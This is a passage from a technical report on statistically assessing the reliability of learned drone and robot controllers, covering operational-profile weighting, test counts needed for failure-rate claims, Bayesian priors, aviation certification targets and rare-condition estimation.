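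Zhao and colleagues work out when testing every group equally finds a fault more reliably than drawing tests from the profile. If a single fault affects only one of *n* groups, equal testing is better when that group's usage weight is well below 1/*n* and worse when it is well above. In the drone example, suppose one fault causes all the failures in the combined cell. A tester who draws 1,000 flights from the profile will miss it about 82 percent of the time, because on average only one flight falls in that cell. With 250 flights in each cell, the tester is practically certain to find it. For a fault that affects only ordinary flight, drawing from the profile is better, but the chance of finding the fault is only 9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for equal testing.

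### When the weights are estimates too

Weights also come from limited data, and Dong and colleagues include their uncertainty in the variance. If p_i and θ_i are independent, the variance of their product has three parts. Adding these over all cells gives

V[θ] = Σ (E[θ_i]² V[p_i] + E[p_i]² V[θ_i] + V[p_i] V[θ_i]).

The first term is the error from the weights, the second is the sampling error from the tests, and the third is usually tiny.

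Suppose the company estimated its weights from a log of 2,000 independent flights, with 1,880, 100, 18 and 2 in the four cells. The variance of each weight is then p_i(1 − p_i)/2,000. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of θ from 0.97 to 1.72 per 10,000, and the weights now account for about two thirds of the variance. Almost all of their contribution comes from the combined cell, which has only two flights.

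The company would reduce this estimate's standard error more by logging another 2,000 flights than by simulating another 120,000. Doubling the log to 4,000 flights would lower it from 1.72 to about 1.39, while running four times as many simulated flights in every cell would lower it to 1.50.

The formula assumes that the weights and failure probabilities are all independent of one another. The weights cannot be strictly independent, because they must sum to one, so if one is too high, the others together must be too low. For weights counted from independent flights, the covariance between any two is −p_i p_j/M, where M is the number of flights in the log. In the four-cell example, omitting these covariances changes the weights' contribution to the variance by only 0.3 percent.

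The omission matters more when cells are about equally dangerous. Suppose two cells each contain half the flights and both have a failure probability of 0.01. Moving weight between them doesn't change θ, so errors in the weights add no uncertainty to it. With a log of 2,000 flights, however, the formula still attributes a standard error of 1.6 per 10,000 to the weights. In both cases the formula overstates the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it.

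Shared weather can cause the opposite error. If next year is windier than the year in the log, the gust cell and the combined cell will both receive more flights than expected. Suppose each of these weights is uncertain by half its value. The standard error is 1.1 per 10,000 if the two are treated as independent, but 1.5 per 10,000 if they rise and fall together.

Errors in weights taken from a smooth density are also correlated. In Dong and colleagues' test problem, the bandwidth was fifty times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells had nearly the same error. If the errors in a block of 50 by 50 equally risky cells were identical, the variance of the block's contribution would be 2,500 times what the formula gives.

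Multiplying the average weight by the average failure probability can bias the estimate when the two vary together. Suppose calm and stormy years are equally likely, and the combined cell has a weight of 0.0005 and a failure probability of 0.1 in a calm year, but 0.0015 and 0.3 in a stormy one. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.2, so the estimate is 2 failures per 10,000 flights. The actual rates are 0.5 in a calm year and 4.5 in a stormy year, which average 2.5. Separate cells for moderate and violent gusts would reduce this bias.

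Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. They suggest that Bayesian estimates with joint priors could replace this assumption. A tester could draw many sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so that each set sums to one, and calculate θ for every set. To account for shared weather, the tester would have to draw whole days or seasons.

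The tester can also give θ as a range. Tunctürk and colleagues combine their failure probabilities over a set of possible profiles, using the imprecise Dirichlet model described earlier. With the company's log and *s* = 2, the tester adds two imaginary flights and places both first in the safest cell, then in the most dangerous one. θ then ranges from 4.39 to 6.38 per 10,000. The weights sum to one in both cases, but the range does not account for chance variation in the log or the tests.

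### Four steps for assessing a classifier

Dong and colleagues developed their formula as part of a method for estimating how often a classifier gives the wrong answer. They divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate each cell's weight, test the network within each cell, and combine the results.

Each cell has to be small enough that all its inputs share the same correct answer. The method relies on the observation that, in real image datasets, images of different classes always differ by at least some minimum distance, 2*r*. In the test problem with points in a unit square, the estimate of *r* was 0.004013, so Dong and colleagues made each cell 0.004 wide.

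They weight the cells with a kernel density and test each cell with random inputs, which they assume are spread evenly over it. If all the data in a cell have the same label, they treat that label as the correct answer for the tests. If the labels conflict, they set the cell's failure probability to 1. If the cell contains no data, they treat the network's own most common prediction for random inputs in that cell as the correct answer. This is a weak point because a network that makes the same wrong prediction throughout an empty cell gets a failure probability of zero there.

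The last step calculates a mean and an upper bound from the weighted sum and the variance formula. The table shows the results for three artificial datasets and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The image results come from the 2021 version of the method by Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted estimate |
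|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a unit square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

As expected, weighting raises the estimate above the plain average in the unit square, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. For the sparse data and CIFAR10, the profile is nearly flat, so weighting changes little.

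The gap between the weighted estimates and the ordinary test error is harder to accept. The method assumes that the dataset represents real use. If it does, the ordinary test error is already an estimate of reliability, as noted in the first section. For the unit square, however, the weighted estimate is less than a third of the test error. Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells to mean that the network is robust to small changes in its inputs. The votes in empty cells may also hide some errors.

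The MNIST result also depends heavily on details of the method. The weighted estimate fell from 3.7 percent in the 2021 version to 0.047 percent in the later one, about 77 times lower, for a network with the same training and test errors. The later version used neighbourhoods of a different size and picked them at random, whereas the earlier one tested the 170,000 cells with the largest weights. Sampling error alone could hardly explain the difference.

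The published upper bounds for the three artificial datasets match the mean plus 1.96 times the figure in the variance column, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. If that column contains variances, the 97.5 percent bound for the unit square should be about 0.88 percent, not the published 0.49 percent. If it contains standard deviations, the bounds are right and the column is mislabeled.

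When there are too many cells to test, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough of the largest ones to include, for example, 99 percent of use, then giving the rest either a failure probability of 1 or the average of the tested cells. In the drone example, the three largest cells contain 99.9 percent of flights. If the tester applies their average to the remaining flights, θ is 2.4 per 10,000, which leaves out nearly half the true risk. Counting every remaining flight as a failure gives 12.4 per 10,000, almost three times the true figure. The second choice is safe but may lead the company to reject an acceptable drone.

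### Image recognition on two vehicles

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated BlueROV2, the small underwater vehicle also used in the docking study. It followed waypoints through a virtual tank, and a network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting made little difference. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, gave a lower estimated failure probability than ordinary training.

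In the second case, a real wheeled robot called Jackal had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the network's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and judging by the reliability estimates, the training could do more harm than good.

Both studies assessed image recognition. The underwater vehicle followed its path with a conventional controller, so the results do not show how a learned controller would perform. A wrong label does not necessarily cause an accident. Dong and colleagues therefore drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to trace how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to an underwater structure. They suggested using the record of human divers or remote operators to set an acceptable risk, but noted that little data may be available.

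### A learned controller for underwater docking

*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* applies a similar weighted sum to its docking controller, treating one attempt from a random starting state as the demand. Instead of running repeated tests within a cell, it calculates every position the vehicle could reach.

The calculation starts from a small box of states around the measured starting state, to allow for sensor errors. It bounds the commands the network could give for any state in the box, then the states the vehicle could reach next, and repeats this for each step. If the resulting strip of possible paths never touches the cage or another unsafe area, every start in the box is safe. Otherwise, the study counts the box as unsafe.

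Each set of possible values is represented as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. The network's activation functions, the simple operations that follow each weighted sum, make this difficult. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. An earlier tool, POLAR, always approximates ReLU with a polynomial, which takes time and adds error. The new version uses the polynomial only if the possible inputs include both negative and positive numbers. Otherwise it sets the output to zero or copies the input, both of which are exact.

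In a comparison with 500 samples on one processor core, the new version averaged 6.7 seconds and POLAR averaged 128.5. The new version's smaller errors matter even more than its speed, because POLAR's bounds grew so quickly that almost every starting box appeared unsafe, and the study left POLAR out of the reliability comparison.

That comparison used 500 starting states and data from a real tank. As expected, the reachability method gave more conservative results than random simulation, because it counts a box as unsafe if any path within the bounds, however unlikely, might hit something. Some of those paths may exist only because the bounds are too wide. The difference between the two methods therefore combines real but rare collisions with errors in the calculation, and the comparison does not separate them.

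This all-or-nothing rule works only with small cells. In the four-cell drone example, every cell contains at least one failed flight, so a correct reachability calculation would mark all four as unsafe and set θ to 1. Dividing ordinary flight into thousands of smaller cells could confine its failures to a few of them, but each cell would then need its own usage weight.

The study's formula multiplies each box's result by a probability density and adds up the products for the sampled boxes. To get a probability, the tester has to convert the densities to weights and allow for the boxes left out. If the sampled boxes contain 30 percent of use and a tenth of that use is unsafe, the unadjusted sum is 3 percent, but the estimate for the whole profile should be 10 percent. If the tester has already drawn the starts from the profile, weighting them again causes the double counting described earlier.

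The controller's estimated reliability was low, which the study attributes to training that rewarded quick docking and left out safety. The estimate stabilized as the number of starts increased, but 500 starts reveal little about rare ones. A kind of start with a usage weight of 0.001 would be missing from a sample of that size about 61 percent of the time. The study's check on whether its profile had converged has the same limit, as well as the problems described earlier.

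### Random starts in a tank as a profile

According to the study, its random starts "naturally generated" the operational profile, but that profile reflects how the experimenters chose the starts. A different choice could change the failure estimate a great deal. Suppose a controller fails on 5 percent of approaches from the front of the cage and 30 percent from the side. With starts divided equally between the two, its failure probability is 17.5 percent. If nine tenths of returning vehicles approach from the front, it is 7.5 percent, and if nine tenths approach from the side, it is 27.5 percent.

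One argument for random starts is that operators can partly control where docking begins. They could have a conventional controller bring the vehicle to a chosen area in front of the cage before the learned one takes over. The company would then choose the starting distribution and could test with it. But it would still have to measure how accurately the conventional controller reaches that area, and how often currents or murky water interfere.

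The experimenters started the physical runs from random points, but only from those the calculation had already marked as safe, to avoid crashing the real vehicle into the cage. A collision from one of these points would have exposed an error in the model. However, successful runs from safe points do not show how often the vehicle would fail from the others, so their success rate is not an estimate for the whole profile.

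### What an aircraft would need

The starting state of a flying drone is harder to sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller and a state described by 12 numbers. Dividing each number into five bands would give about 244 million cells. The requirement concerned only height, so a tester who knew which two numbers affected height would need only 25 cells. For a requirement such as "do not hit the wall", more of the 12 numbers would matter.

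The quadrotor study draws starting states at random instead of using a grid. With a million samples, it put the failure probability at no more than 1.38 percent, close to the 1.37 percent it found with 100 million. A million simulated starts would be feasible for many learned controllers, but a company would need to replace the study's nominal distribution with one that describes its own flights.

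An aircraft's profile must also include what happens after the start. For a landing, the wind record should run until touchdown. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) defines a learned controller's landing capability as its average success probability over a distribution of operating conditions, which can include wind, starting altitude, starting velocity and sensor noise. This average is the weighted sum for continuous conditions, but it measures successes instead of failures.

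Wind also makes reachability harder to calculate. The docking study reports that its method needs a complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings and is still difficult to apply to larger problems. For a drone, the calculation would have to allow for every possible gust at every step. If gusts could change the drone's speed by half a metre per second in either direction, and the controller did not correct for this, the strip of possible positions would be ten metres wide after ten seconds. A good controller would keep the real drone much closer to its path, but the calculation has to model those corrections accurately or its bounds will spread in the same way.

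The method would be easiest to apply to the last few seconds of a landing. Suppose a conventional controller flies the approach and a learned one takes over ten metres above the pad. The company could log the drone's position, speed and tilt at every handover, and the wind from that height to the ground. The learned controller would not affect the handover state in that flight, so the company could collect these states before the learned controller had ever flown and use the same log to test each new version.

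## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The estimates in the previous section depended on failures during tests. If a good controller completes every test flight, its estimated failure probability is zero, which is too optimistic. The tester can still calculate an upper bound, the highest failure probability reasonably consistent with the test record.

### Flights with no failures, or with one

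Suppose a drone fails on each flight with probability θ, and the tester draws *n* independent flights from the operational profile. All *n* flights succeed with probability (1 − θ)^*n*. If θ is 1 in 10,000, the drone has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure and a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000.

To claim with 95 percent confidence that θ is below a bound *b*, the tester needs enough failure-free flights that a drone with θ = *b* would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all:

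(1 − *b*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *b*) ≈ 3/*b*.

For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 flights. If one flight fails, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − *b*)^*n* + *nb*(1 − *b*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 4.74/*b*.

| Claimed bound on θ | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure | Time without a failure, at 1,000 flights a day |
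|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

The 95 percent confidence level means that a drone with a failure rate above the bound would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this drone's failure rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

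A drone has to be much more reliable than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If the claim is 1 failure in 10,000 flights, a drone that fails once in 20,000 is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 flights without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, it can fail no more than about once in 285,000 flights.

The bound also depends on how the tester divides the flights among cells. Suppose the company in the four-cell example had seen no failures in its 40,000 tests. If it had drawn them from the profile, the bound would be 3/40,000, or 0.75 failures per 10,000 flights. With 10,000 tests in each cell, it is 3 × 0.94/10,000, or 2.8 per 10,000, because ordinary flight makes up 94 percent of use but received a quarter of the tests. In general, the bound is three times the largest value of p_i/n_i, where n_i is the number of tests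 in cell i. Flights in an untested cell might all fail, so the tester has to add that cell's whole usage weight to the bound.

### Continuing after a failure

A tester who planned 30,000 flights and saw one failure might decide to continue to 47,400. This gives the drone two chances to pass. A drone with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The tester can avoid this by deciding before the first flight how to handle failures.

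Engineers will often want to correct the controller after a failure. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired software is to run it for a long time without a failure. Repairing a neural network usually means training it further, which can change its output in every condition. Engineers would then find it hard to argue that the old version's flights should count towards the 30,000 that the new version needs.

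### Failures per flight and per flight hour

Aviation targets are often rates per flight hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of a failure during a flight of *t* hours is

θ = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*.

For a 20-minute flight, *t* is one third. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight is therefore about 3 in 10,000 per flight hour, and a target of 1 in a billion per hour is about 1 in 3 billion per flight. The 30,000 failure-free flights total 10,000 flight hours.

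In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculate the probability of failure over time from the probability of failure on each input. If software fails on each input with probability *p* and receives *K* inputs an hour, it fails within *t* hours with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). A controller that runs 100 times a second receives 360,000 inputs an hour, so a target of 1 failure in a billion hours allows about 3 failures in 10^15 control steps. The formula leaves out the correlation between steps described earlier.

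The conversion from flights to hours also assumes that every minute of flight is equally dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that safety-related failures of flight controls are most likely at take-off and landing, so they suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible. Suppose 8 of 100,000 twenty-minute flights fail at take-off or landing and 2 fail in between. An hour-long flight has about three times as much flying in between but still only one take-off and one landing, so about 14 in 100,000 would fail, while the constant-rate formula gives 30.

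Some risks hardly depend on flight time. If one parcel in 10,000 is so badly attached that the drone crashes within a minute, longer flights will not have more of these crashes. A company that changes its routes should therefore recalculate the risk for each phase of flight instead of multiplying the old rate by the new flight time.

### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted requirement for critical computers is the airliner requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They argue that this is not absurdly strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the computer would be only one of many systems on board.

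Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one per billion hours by watching the software run. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior opinion, who has seen a program run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of another billion.

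Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails with probability 1 in a billion on a 10-hour mission. A tester running one copy would expect to wait over a million years to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the expected wait to 114 years, but they say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure would also be too little for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

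They considered two ways around this. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, their extrapolation required removing 17 faults, and finding the last would take about 22 billion test cases. If the software handles one input a minute and tests run 1,000 times faster than that, finding this fault alone would take 42 years.

The other is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are unrelated, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about 1 failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are related, the rate could be as high as 1 failure in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, because showing that two programs almost never fail together takes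 as much testing as demonstrating the low failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini add that even programs developed independently tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 1 percent of flights meet strong gusts, and two learned controllers each fail on 1 percent of those flights and on no others. Each controller then fails on 1 flight in 10,000 overall. If their failures are independent within gusty flights, both fail on 1 flight in a million, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in 100 million. Controllers trained in the same simulator would probably do worse, because they would share the simulator's errors.

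Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Three billion flights of 20 minutes are a billion flight hours, which 1,000 processors could simulate in about six weeks if each ran 1,000 times faster than real time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that such tests are feasible, but say that doubts about the test equipment and the check for correct results then limit the failure rate that can be claimed. For example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits an effect that makes the real drone fail once in 10,000 flights. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the probability of failure per flight, which is a hundred times a target of 1 in a billion.

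They also deny having set a universal limit, such as the 1 in 10,000 that others have attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence there is.

### Combining tests with prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a controller before they test it. Engineers may have verified a simple backup system, or the same team may have built earlier controllers with good records. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the results of test flights. The method is the same one used earlier to combine a pilot's opinion with a flight log, but the prior now describes θ instead of a usage weight.

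Littlewood and Strigini accept this approach in principle but expect only a modest gain from it. If a team's last *n* products all met their target, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 90 percent after eight successes in a row. But if the target is one failure in a million flights, confirming each success would take about 3 million failure-free flights.

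A full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of θ, is also hard to choose. An assessor may have good reasons for one or two statements about θ but have to invent the rest of the prior. When tests produce few or no failures, the invented part can determine the conclusion about θ.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of inventing a full prior. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars.

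Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that θ is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is below a less demanding bound *b*. With no failures in testing, the worst prior puts all of that 90 percent exactly at ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10 percent just above *b*. A much worse drone would probably reveal itself by failing, while one just above *b* breaks the claim and is hardest to detect. If *q* is the prior confidence in the goal, the confidence in the claim after *n* failure-free flights is at least

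*q*(1 − ε)^*n* / [*q*(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

The table shows how many flights a drone would need for 95 percent confidence that θ is below 1 in 10,000, if the goal is 1 in a million.

| Prior confidence that the drone meets the goal | Failure-free flights needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor already has 95 percent confidence before the first flight, so the tests contribute nothing. The method protects against invented detail in the prior, but not against a value of *q* that is too high.

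Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical formula requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer needs only 69 million. An assessor with 10 percent prior confidence needs 476 million, almost seven times as many.

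Even unlimited failure-free driving would not support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because neither the assessor nor the method provides a reason to believe the failure rate is below that goal.

A single failure can remove the advantage of a strong prior. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, if one fatality occurs during testing, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a stricter claim of 0.412 fatal events per 100 million miles. An assessor with a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion. Their "classical" figure of 243 million miles is the distance in which one fatality would be expected at the claimed rate, so it is not comparable with the other two.

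The figure of 3.88 billion miles also depends on the lowest fatality rate assumed possible, which hardly matters when there are no failures. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at 1 in 10^15 per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failure. After a fatality, the worst prior puts the 90 percent probability at this minimum, where a fatality would have been almost impossible. If the minimum were 1 in 10^12, the same calculation would give 2.2 billion miles. An assessor should therefore justify the minimum as carefully as the goal.

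The method can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next. If the old version has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles and the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million. For a retrained drone controller, 99 percent confidence would be hard to justify without extensive comparisons between the two versions.

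Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the prior confidence could come from simple safety systems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This will probably be harder for a drone, because a drone in trouble has to keep flying until it can land.

### How aviation assigns targets

To set failure-rate targets for an aircraft, engineers list its functions, work out how each could fail, and assign a severity to each failure. More severe failures get lower permitted probabilities and stricter development rules.

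Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) adapt this procedure to learned software in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They ask the applicant to begin with a complete list of operating conditions "and their expected proportions". They call this list an operational design domain, but because it includes proportions, it is an operational profile. They also want rare cases in the test set to be weighted by how likely they are in operation.

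Their illustrative targets for an aircraft landing by camera include the following. The last column applies the failure-free formula.

| Function | Failure | Severity | Target per approach | Failure-free approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Runway detection | Runway not detected | Major | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

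In this example, only runway detection uses machine learning, and testing could feasibly show that it meets its target. The target is relatively lenient because the network does not operate the controls and conventional systems check its output. Aviation failure rates are usually given per flight hour, so a per-approach rate has to be converted before the two are compared. For a drone that makes one approach in each 20-minute flight, 1 in a billion per approach is 3 in a billion per flight hour.

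A learned flight controller commands the motors directly, so its failure could be classed as catastrophic if a crash might kill someone. Adding a conventional backup can make the learned controller's own target achievable. Suppose the backup saves the drone in all but 1 in 1,000 of the learned controller's failures. The learned controller could then fail once in a million flights, and the whole drone would still meet a target of one failure in a billion flights.

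At 95 percent confidence for each part, this would take about 3 million failure-free flights and 3,000 successful rescues, instead of 3 billion flights. However, the rescues have to start from the situations in which the learned controller fails, because a gust that caused the failure, for example, may still be blowing when the backup takes over.

Flight tests for certification do not normally provide such probabilities. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu describe how the US Navy tests an aircraft first against its contract and then in realistic missions. In both stages the Navy looks for problems at the edges of the permitted conditions, so the tests are closer to fault-finding than to sampling from an operational profile. The autonomous helicopter that Costello, Jewell and Xu examined could choose a landing site under controlled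 conditions but lacked a pilot's judgement when it met unexpected obstacles or several malfunctions at once.

### Rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was still developing its requirements for learned aviation software in September 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal, made in November 2025, and that proposals for particular areas of aviation would follow. A concept paper in June extended EASA's work to reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned drone controllers. The US FAA is still developing guidance too, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, which lists infrequent operating conditions among the difficulties.

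In the EU, drone flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment of the operation. In the United States, the existing rule for small drones, Part 107, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, although Crassidis notes in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that regulators have sometimes granted waivers.

In August 2025, the FAA published Part 108, a proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Neither Part 108 nor EASA's proposal was yet in force, so neither required companies to submit a usage distribution.

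Part 108 could nevertheless change the distribution itself. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. If pilots changed how they flew as a result, testers would need new usage weights for encounters with those aircraft.

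## Estimating failures in rare and unrecorded conditions

Rare conditions cause three problems for a company that wants to claim a low failure rate. It may not know how often some conditions occur, such as gusts combined with a poor satellite signal. It may know the frequency but need millions of simulated flights to observe even a few failures. Or the drone may crash because of something missing from the profile, such as a wall of mirrored glass. More simulation mostly helps with rare failures. Estimating unknown frequencies requires better records, and someone has to discover a missing condition before its frequency can be estimated.

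### Cells with no logged flights

In the four-cell example, two of the 2,000 logged flights met both gusts and a poor satellite signal. If the true weight is 0.001, a log of this size has a 14 percent chance of containing no such flights. A tester who then set the weight to zero would leave out the condition that causes 46 percent of the risk.

The formula for failure-free flights also works for conditions that have not occurred. After 2,000 independent flights without the combination, its weight could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.0015, at 95 percent confidence. The drone fails on a fifth of such flights, so the combination could add up to 3 failures per 10,000 flights, more than the other three cells together (2.4).

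That limit is too low if flights share conditions. If the company made its 2,000 flights on 100 days, and all flights on a day met the same conditions, the upper limit would be 3/100. The cell could then add 60 failures per 10,000 flights. The right figure is probably in between, because signal quality depends more on the route than on the day.

Measuring a small weight takes much more data than putting a limit on it. The relative standard error of a count is about one divided by its square root, so a standard error of 20 percent requires about 25 flights in the cell. If the cell's weight is 0.001, getting those 25 takes about 25,000 flights in total. If flights in the cell come in groups of five on the same gusty afternoons, 25 of them count as only five independent events. The standard error is then 45 percent, and the company needs 125,000 flights to reduce it to 20 percent.

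### Rare combinations

Separate records of gusts and signal quality don't show how often gusts and poor signal occur together. In the four-cell example, multiplying the two frequencies gave only about half the true joint weight. Multiplication probably underestimates the combination in practice too, because tall buildings both block satellite signals and create turbulence. Given only the separate frequencies in the example, θ could be anywhere from 2.5 failures per 10,000 flights, if gusts and poor signal never coincide, to 21.8, if every flight with a poor signal also meets gusts. A tester who has only the separate frequencies should report this range or find out how the two conditions are related.

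Katz and colleagues stress the same point for encounter models, which have to reproduce how variables depend on each other as well as each variable's distribution. Their example is that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. A model that drew altitude and speed independently would put too many fast aircraft near the ground, where a parcel drone would meet them.

The company needs fewer flights to measure how often a poor signal and gusts occur together if it estimates two shares separately. About 1 flight in 100 has a poor signal, and about 1 in 10 of those flights also meets gusts. A log of 5,000 flights gives the first share to within 14 percent. For the second, 450 independent readings from wind sensors in the streets where drones lose their signal give the same precision. Multiplying the two shares gives the joint weight to within 20 percent, with a fifth of the flights that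 direct measurement would need. The readings have to come from the hours when drones fly there and be far enough apart to count as independent.

### Gusts stronger than any on record

No sensor can measure the frequency of a gust that has not yet happened. For a quantity with a scale, such as wind speed, a tester can extrapolate from the strongest values on record. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, supplies a family of curves for this. Beyond a high enough threshold *u*, the tail of most common distributions approximately follows

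P(gust > *u* + *y*, given gust > *u*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

σ sets the scale of the excess over the threshold, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). When ξ is positive, the probability of very strong gusts falls slowly as speed increases. A negative ξ puts an upper limit on gust speed.

Suppose a mast records the strongest gust on each of 1,000 days. On 50 of those days, the strongest gust exceeds 12 metres per second, by an average of 2 metres per second. The table shows what three tail distributions with that average excess imply.

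| Shape ξ | Gust above 20 m/s | Gust above 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 day in 4,900 | Never |
| 0 | 1 day in 1,100 | 1 day in 13,300 |
| 0.2 | 1 day in 640 | 1 day in 2,500 |

With 50 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the tester can hardly tell from the record which of the three rows is right. At 20 metres per second, their estimates differ by a factor of nearly eight. A gust of 25 metres per second is impossible under one row and expected about every seven years under another. The tester should report the whole range and be wary of any estimate for gusts far stronger than the strongest on record.

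The calculation assumes that the values above the threshold are independent, so a storm that lasts three days should count once, with its strongest gust. It also assumes that the strongest gusts have the same causes as the merely strong ones. If winter gales produced all 50 values, they are of little use for predicting the sudden downdraughts of a summer thunderstorm. The site and climate must also stay the same, and the record has to include days when the drones stayed on the ground.

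The tester still has to convert a frequency per day into a usage weight, because most flights on a stormy day will miss the strongest gust and the company will cancel many of them. The tester also needs a failure probability for these gusts, which cannot be estimated from the wind record. For extreme steady winds, simple physics may be enough. A drone with a top airspeed of 18 metres per second cannot make headway against a wind of 20, whatever its controller does, so the tester can set the failure probability to 1 for a delivery into that wind.

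### How much of the profile is still unseen

Many conditions have no scale along which to extrapolate. With the grid of 625 cells from the second section, a tester may simply want to know how often future flights will land in cells that are still empty. I. J. Good published an estimate for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N_1 cells contain exactly one of the *M* logged flights, then

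P(next flight falls in an unseen cell) ≈ N_1/*M*.

To see why, suppose we remove one flight from the log and check whether any other flight is in the same cell. If we do this for each of the *M* flights in turn, we find no other flight N_1 times, because N_1 flights are alone in their cells. The fraction N_1/*M* is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next flight will fall in a cell with no recorded flights.

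Suppose 30 cells each contain exactly one of the 2,000 flights. The estimate is then 30/2,000, or 1.5 percent, so at 1,000 flights a day, about 15 would enter a cell with no history. If 1 in 100 of those flights failed, they would add 1.5 failures per 10,000 flights, a third of the total in the four-cell example. The estimate does not show which empty cells the flights will enter or how dangerous those cells are.

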